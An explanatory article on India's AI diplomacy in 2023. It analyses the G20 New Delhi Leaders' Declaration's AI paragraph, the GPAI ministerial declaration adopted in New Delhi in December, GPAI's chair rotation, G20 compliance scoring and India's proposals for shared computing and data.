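# India's AI diplomacy in 2023: the G20 New Delhi declaration and the Global Partnership on AI summit

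## The two forums and India's place in them

In 2023 New Delhi hosted two international meetings at which governments adopted declarations that addressed artificial intelligence (AI). In September the leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies, met under India's presidency and included a passage on AI in their joint declaration. In December ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body of governments and experts concerned only with AI, adopted the second declaration. Neither is legally binding. Indian ministers used the year to speak for the Global South, a political label for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, that has no agreed list of members. India presided over the G20 in 2023 but did not lead GPAI until 2024, a point that many reports get wrong.

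### The G20

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. Heads of government began attending in 2008, and the agenda has since spread from banking and trade to climate, health and AI. *What Does the G20 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists nineteen countries as members, along with the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The nineteen include every country in the G7, an older group of rich democracies, as well as China, Russia, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Together the members account for about 85 percent of the world's economic output and about two-thirds of its population. A host can influence who attends. The United States left South Africa off its list for the December 2026 summit in Miami and added Poland, according to The Rio Times'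 *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

The G20 has no headquarters or staff. The presidency passes to a new member each year, and that member's officials run dozens of ministerial and working-level meetings. Senior advisers to the leaders, known as "sherpas", negotiate the summit's agenda. Decisions require consensus, so India needed the assent of the Chinese and Russian governments even though neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin came to New Delhi in 2023. Anything India wanted the declaration to say about AI had to be acceptable to the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. Wording agreed this way has wide reach but is unlikely to be specific.

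### GPAI and the OECD principles

GPAI grew out of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a plan that Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron announced in June 2018, ahead of that year's G7 summit. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), they meant it as a counterpart to the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The two governments announced the panel's mandate in December 2018, and the G7 leaders acknowledged the plan at Biarritz in August 2019, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce in Singapore.

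The United States held out until 2020, while every other G7 government supported the panel. Canada and France saw it partly as a check on the American free-market approach to the technology. According to Brookings, the United States joined to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. Brookings also attributes the change of name from "panel" to "partnership" to American entry, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. The dates fit that account only loosely. FCC Singapore reports that Macron announced plans for a "Global Partnership" in October 2019, so if the name was a concession, Canada and France seem to have made it before the United States joined.

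American officials also favoured a home for the group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies to which India does not belong, and they suggested the OECD's principles on AI as its foundation. Those principles come from the OECD Recommendation on AI, a non-binding text of 2019 that the OECD has since updated. Its first half holds five principles for those who develop and use AI:

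- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should be able to challenge the result.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working lives.
- Those who build and run them should answer for how they work.

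The second half contains five recommendations for governments, on research funding, digital infrastructure, flexible regulation, preparing workers and international co-operation. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the group's rulebook, reproduces all ten word for word in an annex, so that a country could join by endorsing the annex without adhering to an OECD instrument. The recommendations encourage investment in open datasets and the sharing of "AI knowledge, as appropriate", but they contain no explicit recommendation that one country give another access to its computing power, which is relevant to India's later proposals.

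At Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders endorsed non-binding AI Principles taken from the OECD's, on which GPAI is also based. As a G20 member, China therefore accepted a version of these principles a year before GPAI was founded, but it has not joined GPAI.

Fifteen members founded the partnership on 15 June 2020: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In their *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI in a manner consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". In November 2022, according to the text in ActuIA, a French magazine on AI, ministers at a summit in Tokyo welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey, which raised the membership from 25 to 29.

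No GPAI rule specifically excludes China. An applicant must endorse the OECD principles. Existing members then assess its commitment to them and how actively it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and ministers decide. Beijing had already accepted similar principles at Osaka, so the endorsement requirement alone would hardly have kept it out. The main obstacle would have been the members' assessment of its conduct, and the American motive for joining suggests that this would have gone against China.

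GPAI's founders gave it a practical role. Its experts, who come from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society, work in groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and produce reports, datasets and tools. Under the 2022 rules, GPAI is to focus on applying AI and carrying out the OECD principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Several governments, including that of the United States, had insisted on this from the start, though many of the experts had expected to help make policy.

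### How each body adopts a text, and what force it has

A G20 declaration needs the agreement of every member, but GPAI's rules are looser. Its Ministerial Council, the yearly meeting of members' ministers, can issue public statements, and a proposal passes without a vote if nobody objects. If a member objects, the proposal needs a two-thirds majority, so with all 29 members voting, it would take ten to block it. In practice a host wants unanimity, and India got it in December 2023, but a lone dissenter still has less leverage under GPAI's rules than under G20 practice.

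G20 agreements have no force in international law, and carrying them out depends on each government's political will. GPAI's founders likewise stated in writing that membership and participation create no legally binding rights or obligations, domestic or international. The strongest measure GPAI's members can take is expulsion. A simple majority of the working-level council can open a review of whether a country is acting consistently with the OECD principles, and ministers can then end its membership by a two-thirds vote. This procedure protects GPAI's founding values but does not enforce ministers' declarations.

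The OECD principles show that texts without legal force can still matter. G20 leaders endorsed a version of them in the year they appeared, and fifteen members founded a new body on them the following year. The 2023 declarations are therefore best judged by whether governments later adopted their wording or committed money and staff to carrying it out.

### The chair rotation and the 2022 vote

Three members lead GPAI's council at a time. Each year the council elects a country as Incoming Support Chair. That country becomes Lead Chair the next year and Outgoing Support Chair the year after. The Lead Chair runs the council's meetings and speaks for the group in public. The Incoming Support Chair has less authority but influences the agenda by proposing themes for the experts' work the following year, which the other members must approve.

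India stood for incoming chair in 2022 and won easily. It received more than two-thirds of first-preference votes, according to an Indian IT ministry statement published in Outlook Business' *India To Take Over Chair Of Global Partnership On AI For 2022-23* (2022). If all 25 members voted, that is at least 17 votes. The rules that ministers approved in Tokyo that same week require only a simple majority. The tally comes from India's own government, but the result is not in doubt. Canada and the United States came next and took two other government seats on the steering committee.

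India was GPAI's Incoming Council Chair in 2023, while Japan was Lead Chair. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers thank Japan as the 2023 Lead Chair, with India as Incoming and France as Outgoing Support Chair. Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* gives the same order, listing India as Incoming Chair in 2023, Lead Chair in 2024 and Outgoing Chair in 2025. News reports confused these roles. The headline in Outlook Business had India taking over the chair for 2022-23, and an IANS story, which ran as Glamsham's *India assumes chair of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that India had "assumed the Chair" in a symbolic takeover from France. The ministry encouraged this reading by describing a takeover, although the same statement listed Japan as Lead Council Chair for the coming year and India as Incoming Council Chair.

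Under the rules, the Lead Chair hosts the annual summit unless members agree otherwise, as they did in 2022 and 2023. France was Lead Chair in 2022, but Japan, next in line, hosted the summit in Tokyo. Japan was Lead Chair in 2023, and India hosted in New Delhi. Someone who saw the Indian prime minister open that December summit could reasonably have assumed that India was Lead Chair. India did host as Lead Chair in July 2024, when the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, listed Japan as the Outgoing Chair and Serbia as the Incoming Chair.

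This affects how much of the December 2023 declaration one can attribute to India. India had a host's influence over the meeting and the right to propose the next year's themes, but Japan held the lead chair's authority. Japan was also chairing the G7 that year and had its own AI initiative there.

### India's position before 2023

India had set out most of its themes well before it hosted the 2023 meetings. In 2018 the finance minister asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to establish a national programme on AI. NITI Aayog responded with the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper that deliberately left out costs and details of execution, pending wider consultation. Its slogan, "#AIforAll", meant "inclusive technology leadership". NITI Aayog said the state should direct AI towards social benefit as well as commercial return, starting with healthcare,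 agriculture, education, cities and transport.

The slogan also applied abroad. The planners wanted India to serve as a "Garage" for emerging and developing economies, a place to build and test systems that similar countries could then copy. They reasoned that India's problems are so large and varied that a solution which works there should work elsewhere. The paper states this more confidently than its evidence supports, since the projects it mentions were still under way. Its argument is about exporting Indian solutions, and it does not show that other developing countries had asked India to speak for them.

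The paper also already covered access to resources. The planners counted the high cost of resources and the lack of usable data among the barriers to adopting AI in India, and called for approaches that "democratize access" to the technology. They proposed common computing infrastructure for research. They also floated a supranational agency to direct research at the field's hardest problems, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund jointly. Their recommendations on rules were more conventional: data protection law, sector-by-sector regulation and the adoption of international standards.

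India made its next formal commitment in the GPAI founding statement of 2020, accepting the OECD Recommendation as the common reference for human rights and democratic values in AI. In November 2022, the junior IT minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar marked India's election with a larger promise, telling the Tokyo meeting that India would work with other members to put in place a framework for using AI for the good of "citizens and consumers across the globe", as Chronicle India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* paraphrased him. The next day, before India's term had begun, the council approved the rules that steer GPAI away from high-level norms, which put a framework in any strong sense outside the group's remit.

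The way India described its claim to leadership was also changing. NITI Aayog had written of "emerging and developing economies". Digital India, describing the 2022 candidacy, presents the country as a front-runner in AI and a major economy of the "Global South". So by the end of 2022, wider access, AI for farming and health, and help for other developing countries were established Indian positions. Other governments had not yet signed up to them as a programme for sharing computing power, data and algorithms.

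### Four texts with similar names

Journalists and officials have used "New Delhi declaration" for four different documents.

| Date | Who adopted it | Official title | China taking part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 September 2023 | G20 leaders | G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration | Yes |
| 13 December 2023 | GPAI ministers | 2023 Ministerial Declaration | No |
| 3–4 July 2024 | GPAI ministers | 2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration | No |
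| 18–19 February 2026 | Participants in the AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi | Yes |

The G20's *New Delhi Leaders' Declaration* (2023) covers the G20's whole agenda, from debt to crypto-assets, and has only one short part on AI. The other three are entirely about AI. The title of the December 2023 text doesn't name a city, but the press called it the New Delhi declaration, as did Jain (2023) in *GPAI adopts New Delhi declaration on artificial intelligence*. In GPAI's *New Delhi Declaration* (2024), which announced the group's merger with the OECD's work on AI, the ministers also called the earlier text the "New Delhi 2023 GPAI Ministerial Declaration".

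The fourth text comes from a different and much larger gathering. India's embassy in Belgrade heads its copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration with the title in the table, where "New Delhi" is the place of the meeting. The state broadcaster called it the "New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The broadcaster counted 88 endorsements; the Indian foreign ministry's list has since reached 92, including China and the United States. GPAI's council also met in New Delhi that week, on 20 February 2026, but the co-chairs issued only a GPAI summary statement (2026), so just two GPAI declarations are named after the city.

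## September 2023: what the G20 leaders agreed on AI

Almost everything the G20 leaders agreed on AI in New Delhi is in one of the declaration's more than eighty paragraphs. It has four sentences and three short commitments under the heading "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". It is paragraph 61, on page 24 of the official PDF on the Indian foreign ministry's website. CAIDP's *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from a Washington research centre on AI policy, gives the same number. The PDF's page headers still read "Zero Draft", apparently left over from the negotiations, but the paragraph matches the G20 text that the University of Toronto publishes.

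### Paragraph 61, clause by clause

The leaders began by saying that rapid progress in AI "promises prosperity" and a larger digital economy. They wanted to solve public problems with AI responsibly, in an inclusive and "human-centric" way that would not endanger anyone's safety or rights.

The third sentence lists concerns that "must be addressed": human rights, privacy, data protection, bias, fairness, ethics, safety, human oversight, accountability, regulation, and the transparency and explainability of AI systems. The leaders did not say who should address them, so governments, companies and international bodies could each assume that the job belonged to another. A government could also accept the whole list without changing its laws. The list does not rank the concerns, and it mixes regulation, which is a means, with ends such as fairness.

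In the fourth sentence, which attracted the most attention, the leaders promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI" to realise AI's potential, "equitably share its benefits" and reduce its risks. They did not specify a forum, a deadline or a type of governance. The words about sharing benefits come closest to India's interest in wider access, but a country can benefit from AI built by others without gaining the computing power, data or models to build its own, and the leaders made no promise about these.

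Three commitments follow:

- The leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and said they would "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI in the digital economy.
- They would pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account.
- They would promote responsible AI for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the targets that UN members set for 2030.

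The first commits members only to try to exchange information. The wording "regulatory/governance" in the second suited members with different policies. The European Union was then negotiating a binding AI law, while the United States relied mainly on voluntary promises from companies, and each could describe its own policy in these terms. The third sets no target and assigns no money.

### What earlier summits had agreed

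G20 leaders had usually given AI no more than a sentence or two. In Buenos Aires, the G20 (2018) promised only to continue its work on AI, emerging technologies and new business platforms. A year later in Osaka, the G20 (2019) committed itself to a "human-centered approach" to AI and welcomed the AI Principles. It also said that responsible AI could help advance the SDGs and backed "agile, flexible" regulation of the digital economy in general.

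The next two summits added little. The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), adopted under the Saudi presidency, contains one sentence on AI, in which leaders promised more discussions with outside groups and took note of a collection of national policy examples. In Rome in 2021, leaders promised to advance implementation of the principles while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups, according to the G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022).

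Two of the three AI commitments made in New Delhi repeat ones made at Osaka. The third, on a pro-innovation approach, extends to AI what the Osaka leaders had already supported for digital policy as a whole. Many of the listed concerns, such as human rights, safety and accountability, also come from the 2019 principles. The main change was that the declaration mentioned international governance. Leaders had previously treated AI as something for each country to manage under shared principles, but in New Delhi they accepted that governance between countries was a proper subject for talks. AI also had its own heading for the first time in a G20 leaders' declaration.

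Although India's presidency spoke for developing countries, paragraph 61 names fewer of their particular concerns than a G20 text adopted four years earlier under Japan's presidency. In June 2019, G20 ministers for trade and the digital economy listed AI's challenges, including changes in the labour market along with "new digital divides and the need for AI capacity building". None of these appears in paragraph 61. The New Delhi leaders did mention digital divides elsewhere in the declaration, including in a clause on the SDGs that refers to AI in passing.

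### Modi's proposal

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the agreement and declared the text adopted during the second working session on 9 September, according to PMIndia's *PM's remarks at the G20 Summit Session 2*, from the website of the prime minister's office. He raised AI governance in the third session the following day, asking for more than the declaration contained.

In the official text of that speech, PMIndia's *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*, Modi recalled the 2019 principles and told the leaders that "we need to take one step further". He proposed that they establish "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance", to which India would contribute suggestions. He said the aim was for all countries to benefit from AI in social and economic development, the workforce, and research.

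He did not define the framework or name a model, institution or timetable for it. When he called for global standards on cryptocurrency in the same speech, he did offer a model, the Basel standards that regulators apply to banks. Near the end he asked the leaders to carry through the summit's main resolutions, listing the environment, the SDGs, corruption, digital public infrastructure and reform of the development banks, but not AI.

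Modi put his framework to the leaders after they had settled the declaration's text, so they neither adopted nor rejected it in paragraph 61. Indian negotiators may have sought something similar in private beforehand, but the public speeches contain no evidence of that. Modi himself distinguished the framework from the declaration when he opened the GPAI summit in December. He said India had "proposed" the framework and the declaration had "reaffirmed" the AI Principles, according to PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023).

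Others besides India wanted to go further. At the same session, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a new global framework for AI (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). She also suggested an oversight body similar to the IPCC, and Germany's finance minister echoed her remarks, according to Bloomberg's *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023). The IPCC was also the model Canada and France first had in mind for GPAI. Modi and von der Leyen both used the word "framework", but she emphasised risk and oversight while he emphasised spreading the benefits, so agreeing that a framework was needed would not have settled what it should do.

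### Digital public infrastructure

India did much better on digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. It could point to its own combination of bank accounts, the Aadhaar identity system and mobile phones, which Modi described in the second session. By his figures, the government had used it to send $360 billion directly to people's accounts over a decade and had prevented about $33 billion in leakage. He recommended the model to the Global South in particular.

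The declaration mentions DPI in the title of its technology chapter and among the twelve commitments in its preamble. AI appears in neither. The declaration also names three DPI products, two of which India would run or had proposed. The table lists them alongside the two items on AI.

| Item | What it involves | What the leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| G20 Framework for Systems of Digital Public Infrastructure | Suggested guidance on developing, deploying and governing DPI | Welcomed it |
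| Global Digital Public Infrastructure Repository | An online collection of systems that G20 members and others choose to share, which India would build and maintain | Welcomed India's plan |
| One Future Alliance | Training, technical help and funding for DPI in low and middle-income countries | Took note of India's proposal |
| G20 AI Principles | The non-binding principles of 2019 | Reaffirmed them |
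| Framework for human-centric AI governance | Modi's proposal of 10 September | Nothing; he made it after they had adopted the text |

These gains were also modest, since all three DPI items are voluntary. The leaders welcomed the guidance and the website but only "took note" of the alliance, which in diplomatic drafting means acknowledging a proposal without approving it. The alliance was the only one of the three that would have provided "adequate funding support" to poorer countries, and so might have cost G20 members money.

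The DPI passage gave India things to build, and others could check whether it had built them. Paragraph 61 offers nothing similar to check for AI, because it contains no AI product, host or proposed fund. Modi made a similar distinction in his third-session speech, when he welcomed the strong framework for DPI that members had "agreed upon" and then proposed one for AI.

### Broad consensus or old principles?

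Some Indian coverage presented the AI passage as a breakthrough. Deccan Herald's headline was *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI*, although the leaders had promised only discussions. Daily Excelsior's *G20 New Delhi Declaration* quoted Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, calling the declaration as a whole a "tremendous achievement".

This view rests on the fact that China, Russia and the United States all accepted a text saying that AI requires human oversight, fairness and respect for human rights. They did so although G20 members were divided over the war in Ukraine, on which the leaders recorded "different views and assessments of the situation". GPAI could not have produced such an agreement, because neither China nor Russia belongs to it. If governments are ever to negotiate common rules on AI, they will need vocabulary that all the major powers accept, and paragraph 61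 added slightly to it.

Sceptics can answer that the leaders reached consensus by staying close to what they had accepted in 2019. China and Russia had already endorsed human-centred principles at Osaka, so they conceded little by repeating them. The newer wording on international governance committed members to talks, in which a government could still oppose any particular scheme.

The agreement was broad, but the sceptical reading fits its commitments better, and later G20 practice also supports that reading. In November 2025 the leaders again reaffirmed the AI Principles, recalling what they had agreed in New Delhi and at Rio de Janeiro in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025). They were still relying on the 2019 principles, and Modi was still asking the G20 for a global agreement on AI, as IANS's *AI must translate into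 global good* reported.

### A perfect score for compliance

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members keep selected summit promises. For AI, it chose the sentence on cooperation and "further discussions". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covers 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024. It gives the maximum score of +1, or 100 percent, to all twenty members assessed (nineteen countries and the European Union).

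Under the scoring rule, a member receives +1 if it acted to promote both international cooperation and discussions on international governance for AI, 0 if it did only the first, and −1 if it did neither. The action need not be new, and a verbal affirmation can count towards the cooperation requirement. Sharing knowledge about AI through the OECD or another international forum also qualifies.

The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024), which covers the months up to 19 May 2024, gave Argentina and Mexico a 0, so the G20 average was +0.90. Argentina had helped organise a seminar on AI and web accessibility, held a regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty", and joined the consensus behind a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. The analysts accepted this as cooperation but found no strong action on international governance. That judgement is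 debatable, because the regional conference dealt with guidelines for regulating AI in South America.

Argentina had risen to +1 by the final report. The additional evidence included a parliamentary meeting it hosted in June 2024, a second UN resolution, and two statements by G20 ministers. It also included membership of a group supporting the G7's AI guidelines, dated 2 May, and the adoption of a Council of Europe convention on AI, dated 17 May. Both events fall within the interim period but are missing from Argentina's interim entry, so part of the improvement came from a fuller list of evidence rather than anything Argentina did after May. The analysts also credited Argentina with "signing" the convention, but the event they list is its adoption, a separate and earlier step.

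India scored +1 in both reports, but the rule did not require it to have advanced the framework that Modi proposed. Hosting GPAI's ministers in December 2023, when they adopted a declaration on AI, would very probably have satisfied both parts of the rule.

The method makes a perfect score easy to reach. The General Assembly adopted its two resolutions by consensus, so every G20 country could claim them, and they appear in almost identical words in the entries for Argentina and Australia. The G20's own ministerial statements also count, so members could comply partly by issuing further statements together. The analysts did not try to establish whether the New Delhi declaration caused any of these actions. The promise itself is partly at fault, because leaders who promise to hold discussions will keep their word if they continue to meet. Although the score is good evidence that governments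 talked a great deal about AI in the following year, it gives almost no reason to think that paragraph 61 prompted them to do so.

### Similar words at Bletchley

Less than two months after the New Delhi summit, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first global AI Safety Summit. The Bletchley Declaration, which Raina and Batra describe as the work of 28 countries, ends with the hope that the benefits of AI can be "harnessed responsibly for good and for all". The heading of paragraph 61 in the New Delhi declaration is nearly identical. The Bletchley signatories also favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks" of using AI, which closely follows the second New Delhi commitment.

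Paragraph 61 and the Bletchley Declaration differ in purpose. The Bletchley signatories focused on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems, and agreed to build a shared understanding of their risks and to develop policies based on those risks. Paragraph 61 does not distinguish frontier systems from others.

The resemblance is too close to be chance, but Bletchley's drafters did not necessarily take their words from India. Britain, a G20 member, had helped negotiate the New Delhi text. It had also published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, so some of the wording in both texts may have come from Britain.

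## December 2023: the GPAI summit and its ministerial declaration

GPAI's members met from 12 to 14 December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley, at Bharat Mandapam, the New Delhi convention centre where G20 leaders had gathered in September. The summit combined a closed meeting of ministers with working sessions for GPAI's experts and a large public fair. The Indian government counted more than 22,000 participants, more than 15,000 of them online, according to India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), which republished the official closing release. All 29 members sent delegates. Over 150 AI experts also took part, and 150 start-ups and technology companies exhibited, according to *GPAI 2023* (2024) in Informatics, an Indian government newsletter.

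The speakers included Britain's AI minister, Viscount Camrose, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, and executives from Google and Amazon's cloud business. Around 30 sessions covered subjects from healthcare to intellectual property. The organisers also arranged an invitation-only briefing on the Bletchley summit and a discussion with members of the UN's advisory body on AI. The government could therefore claim to have brought the year's main AI initiatives together at one event.

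Its release lists ten "major outcomes". Only the first, the declaration, is an agreement among GPAI's members. The others include Modi's call for a global framework, the start-up exhibition and the assertion that "India Shines as Global Hub for AI Innovation".

Ministers met on the afternoon of 13 December in a session that was scheduled for three hours on the summit agenda (GPAI, 2023). Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, told reporters that the meeting had lasted four and a half hours and that the 29 members had adopted the text unanimously, according to Rediff Money's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a news agency report. GPAI has not published a record of the discussion, so the extra time could reflect hard bargaining or long speeches.

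For at least a week, the public had only the minister's account of the declaration. Jain could not obtain the text when reporting its adoption. On 21 December Rajiv Bhatia, a former Indian ambassador, wrote in Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023) that it was still not public. GPAI had posted it by January 2024, when a mailing list contributor linked to it in *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*.

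### Modi's opening speech

Modi opened the summit on the evening of 12 December, the day before ministers met. In the English text from PMIndia, he warned that AI could do more than anything else to develop the 21st century, or to destroy it. He mentioned deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft and the possibility of terrorists obtaining AI-equipped weapons. In September he had talked mainly about spreading AI's benefits. The Bletchley summit had since put the dangers of advanced systems on the diplomatic agenda, and a deepfake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna had caused alarm in India in November.

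He then repeated his September proposal in more detail. He argued that countries already have agreements and protocols on other international issues, so they should create a global framework for the ethical use of AI. It would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools". He wanted governments to complete it "within a given time limit" but did not propose a date.

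Modi put his other ideas as questions. He asked the experts in the hall how much testing a tool should undergo before release, and whether a software watermark could show people that AI had generated a product or piece of information. He put separate questions to experts in India's central and state governments, including whether they could set up an audit that sorted AI tools into red, yellow or green by capability. The audit was therefore an idea for Indian policy rather than a request to GPAI, whose ministers left it out of their declaration.

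| What Modi raised | Whom he asked | Closest match in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| A global framework for the ethical use of AI | All countries | General support for developing "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms" |
| A time limit for completing it | All countries | None |
| Protocols for testing and deploying high-risk or frontier AI | All countries | None, though ministers recognised rapid progress in "advanced AI systems" and the need to reduce risks |
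| A watermark for AI-generated material | Experts at the summit | None, though ministers listed misinformation as a concern |
| A red, yellow and green audit of AI tools | Indian officials and experts | None |

The ministers promised to advance safe AI "within our respective jurisdictions", through regulations, policies and standards as each saw fit, but they adopted no global framework, deadline or testing protocol. GPAI's rules made a stronger outcome unlikely, because they direct the group towards practical projects and away from high-level norms. The timing also made it less likely. The declaration's cover page is marked "For approval", which suggests that officials had a draft ready before Modi spoke.

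The watermark was the closest of his ideas to work GPAI had already done. GPAI's experts had argued that any company releasing a new foundation model, a large general-purpose system on which others build products, should also provide a way to detect what the model produces. Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, described their report in October at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, according to captions published by IGF (2023). In December, ministers promised only in general terms to encourage the adoption of GPAI's work "wherever feasible", although they could have endorsed the experts' recommendation without negotiating a global framework.

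### The main paragraphs

GPAI's 2023 declaration has fourteen paragraphs. Several reaffirm the OECD principles or thank those who ran the group that year. The more substantial ones deal with risk, access to resources, poorer countries, farming and GPAI's own future.

In paragraph 6 the ministers expressed concern about false information, unemployment, opaque or unfair systems, the protection of personal data and intellectual property, and dangers to democracy and human rights. G20 leaders had not mentioned jobs in their AI paragraph. The GPAI ministers also acknowledged that societies need "equitable access to resources" to benefit from AI and "build competitive AI solutions". This went further than the G20's promise to share AI's benefits, because the ministers recognised that countries might want to make the technology as well as use it.

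Under the same sentence, access to resources must be "considered, accounted for, or addressed". Because of the "or", a government could satisfy this requirement by considering the problem and doing nothing more.

In paragraph 8, the ministers extended their support to low and middle-income countries, whether or not they belonged to GPAI. They supported developing, "in a collaborative manner", the knowledge, skills, infrastructure and policies that countries need to use AI and manage its risks. They did not say who would pay or which countries would come first.

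India's clearest gain was in paragraph 9, where ministers adopted sustainable agriculture as "a new thematic priority for GPAI". They wanted AI to help farmers raise production, improve soil and cope with drought and flooding, and also mentioned workers in agricultural supply chains. Unlike most of the declaration, this changed GPAI's programme directly. The request was also easy to grant, because few governments would object to better harvests and Inma Martinez, who chaired GPAI's expert group, had told the October forum about a farming project already under way.

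In paragraph 13, ministers promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity" and to make it a "nodal initiative", or central point, in global cooperation on AI. India had been more ambitious. Kavita Bhatia, an Indian IT ministry official, told the October forum that her government wanted GPAI to play the role in AI standards and information that the World Health Organization plays in health. India had a particular reason to value GPAI's independence because it had a vote there but not at the OECD. Seven months after the declaration, however, the same ministers' group announced a merger with the OECD's AI work.

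### What "collaborative AI" meant

Collaborative AI was the main proposal for India's year as Lead Chair. At the October forum, Bhatia said India wanted fairer access to computing power, data and software testbeds for countries that lacked them. Abhishek Singh, then head of the government's Digital India Corporation, asked whether members could think of "a shared compute infrastructure" and shared datasets for research.

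Paic made an economic argument for the idea. He said a few large private companies do much of the world's AI research and development, while the public sector is far behind and governments spend their money separately. He hoped GPAI could become a public place where countries pooled data and computing power, with help from national research institutes.

Indian ministers described something looser. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, called collaborative AI "in line with our DPI approach", according to Saha (*India hosts fourth GPAI Summit*). CIOTechOutlook (2023) reported that he also spoke of a "collaborative structure" through which AI and its applications could reach many more people. After the ministers' meeting, Chandrasekhar said the idea was for partner countries to create applications together for healthcare, agriculture and other fields.

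Governments would have to give up much more for some of these versions than for others. A government can let others copy a crop-advice application at little expense, much as India offers its digital public infrastructure. But computing time is scarce, and a country that gives some to foreign researchers has less for its own. Modi's speech illustrates the difficulty, since he announced a forthcoming Indian AI mission to build up computing power but said it would serve India's own start-ups and innovators.

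The aims of the summit's session on collaborative AI included discussing how governments could "pool resources necessary for AI innovation" through bodies such as GPAI, and examining the role of companies that supply computing power. The official release covers this session together with one on large language models, and focuses on speech recognition for Indian languages and Bhashini, India's own language technology. It doesn't mention any agreement to pool resources.

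In paragraph 7, the ministers responded to the broader, more expensive version. They named "AI computing, high-quality diverse datasets, algorithms, software, testbeds" and other resources, and acknowledged for the first time in a GPAI ministerial declaration that access to all of these was a matter for the group. This was a success for Indian diplomacy, because neither the OECD principles nor the G20 paragraph contains a comparable list.

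Their promise to act on it was much weaker. Ministers supported India's "intention" to promote collaborative AI by supporting projects that would promote access, but no member undertook to share anything. Any project also had to comply with intellectual property and data protection law, which gives companies and governments legal grounds for refusing to hand over algorithms or data. The wording also limits collaborative AI to partnership "among GPAI Members", although Bhatia had spoken of countries without access in general, most of which were not members.

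The ministers had also used the word "intention" in Tokyo in 2022, when they supported Japan's intention to use its year as Lead Chair to make society more resilient through AI. Members seem to endorse each new Lead Chair's theme as a courtesy.

India proposed sustainable agriculture and collaborative AI as new themes in 2023, and GPAI added both to its agenda, according to the OECD's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025). In July 2024 India held another session on collaborative AI, where speakers mostly described what was still missing. Anirudh Suri, an Indian technology investor, said companies with computing resources needed to open them to researchers and start-ups in the Global South, according to GPAI's record of the event. Mathieu Marcotte, a director at the Montreal centre that supports GPAI's experts, said governments were failing to carry out solutions they had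 already agreed on, and blamed a lack of political will and too little support for developing countries.

### Changes from the Tokyo declaration

GPAI's ministers had adopted only one earlier declaration, in Tokyo (GPAI, 2022). It has thirteen short paragraphs. The New Delhi text is about twice as long, partly because of events between the two. ChatGPT appeared eight days after the Tokyo declaration, which does not mention generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. By December 2023, ministers wanted GPAI to deal with generative AI.

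India's influence is easier to see in the passages on equitable access, low and middle-income countries and agriculture, subjects that are absent from the Tokyo text. The ministers in Tokyo referred to a "development-oriented" society and welcomed four new members, including Senegal, but did not commit to recruiting more poor countries or helping them build AI.

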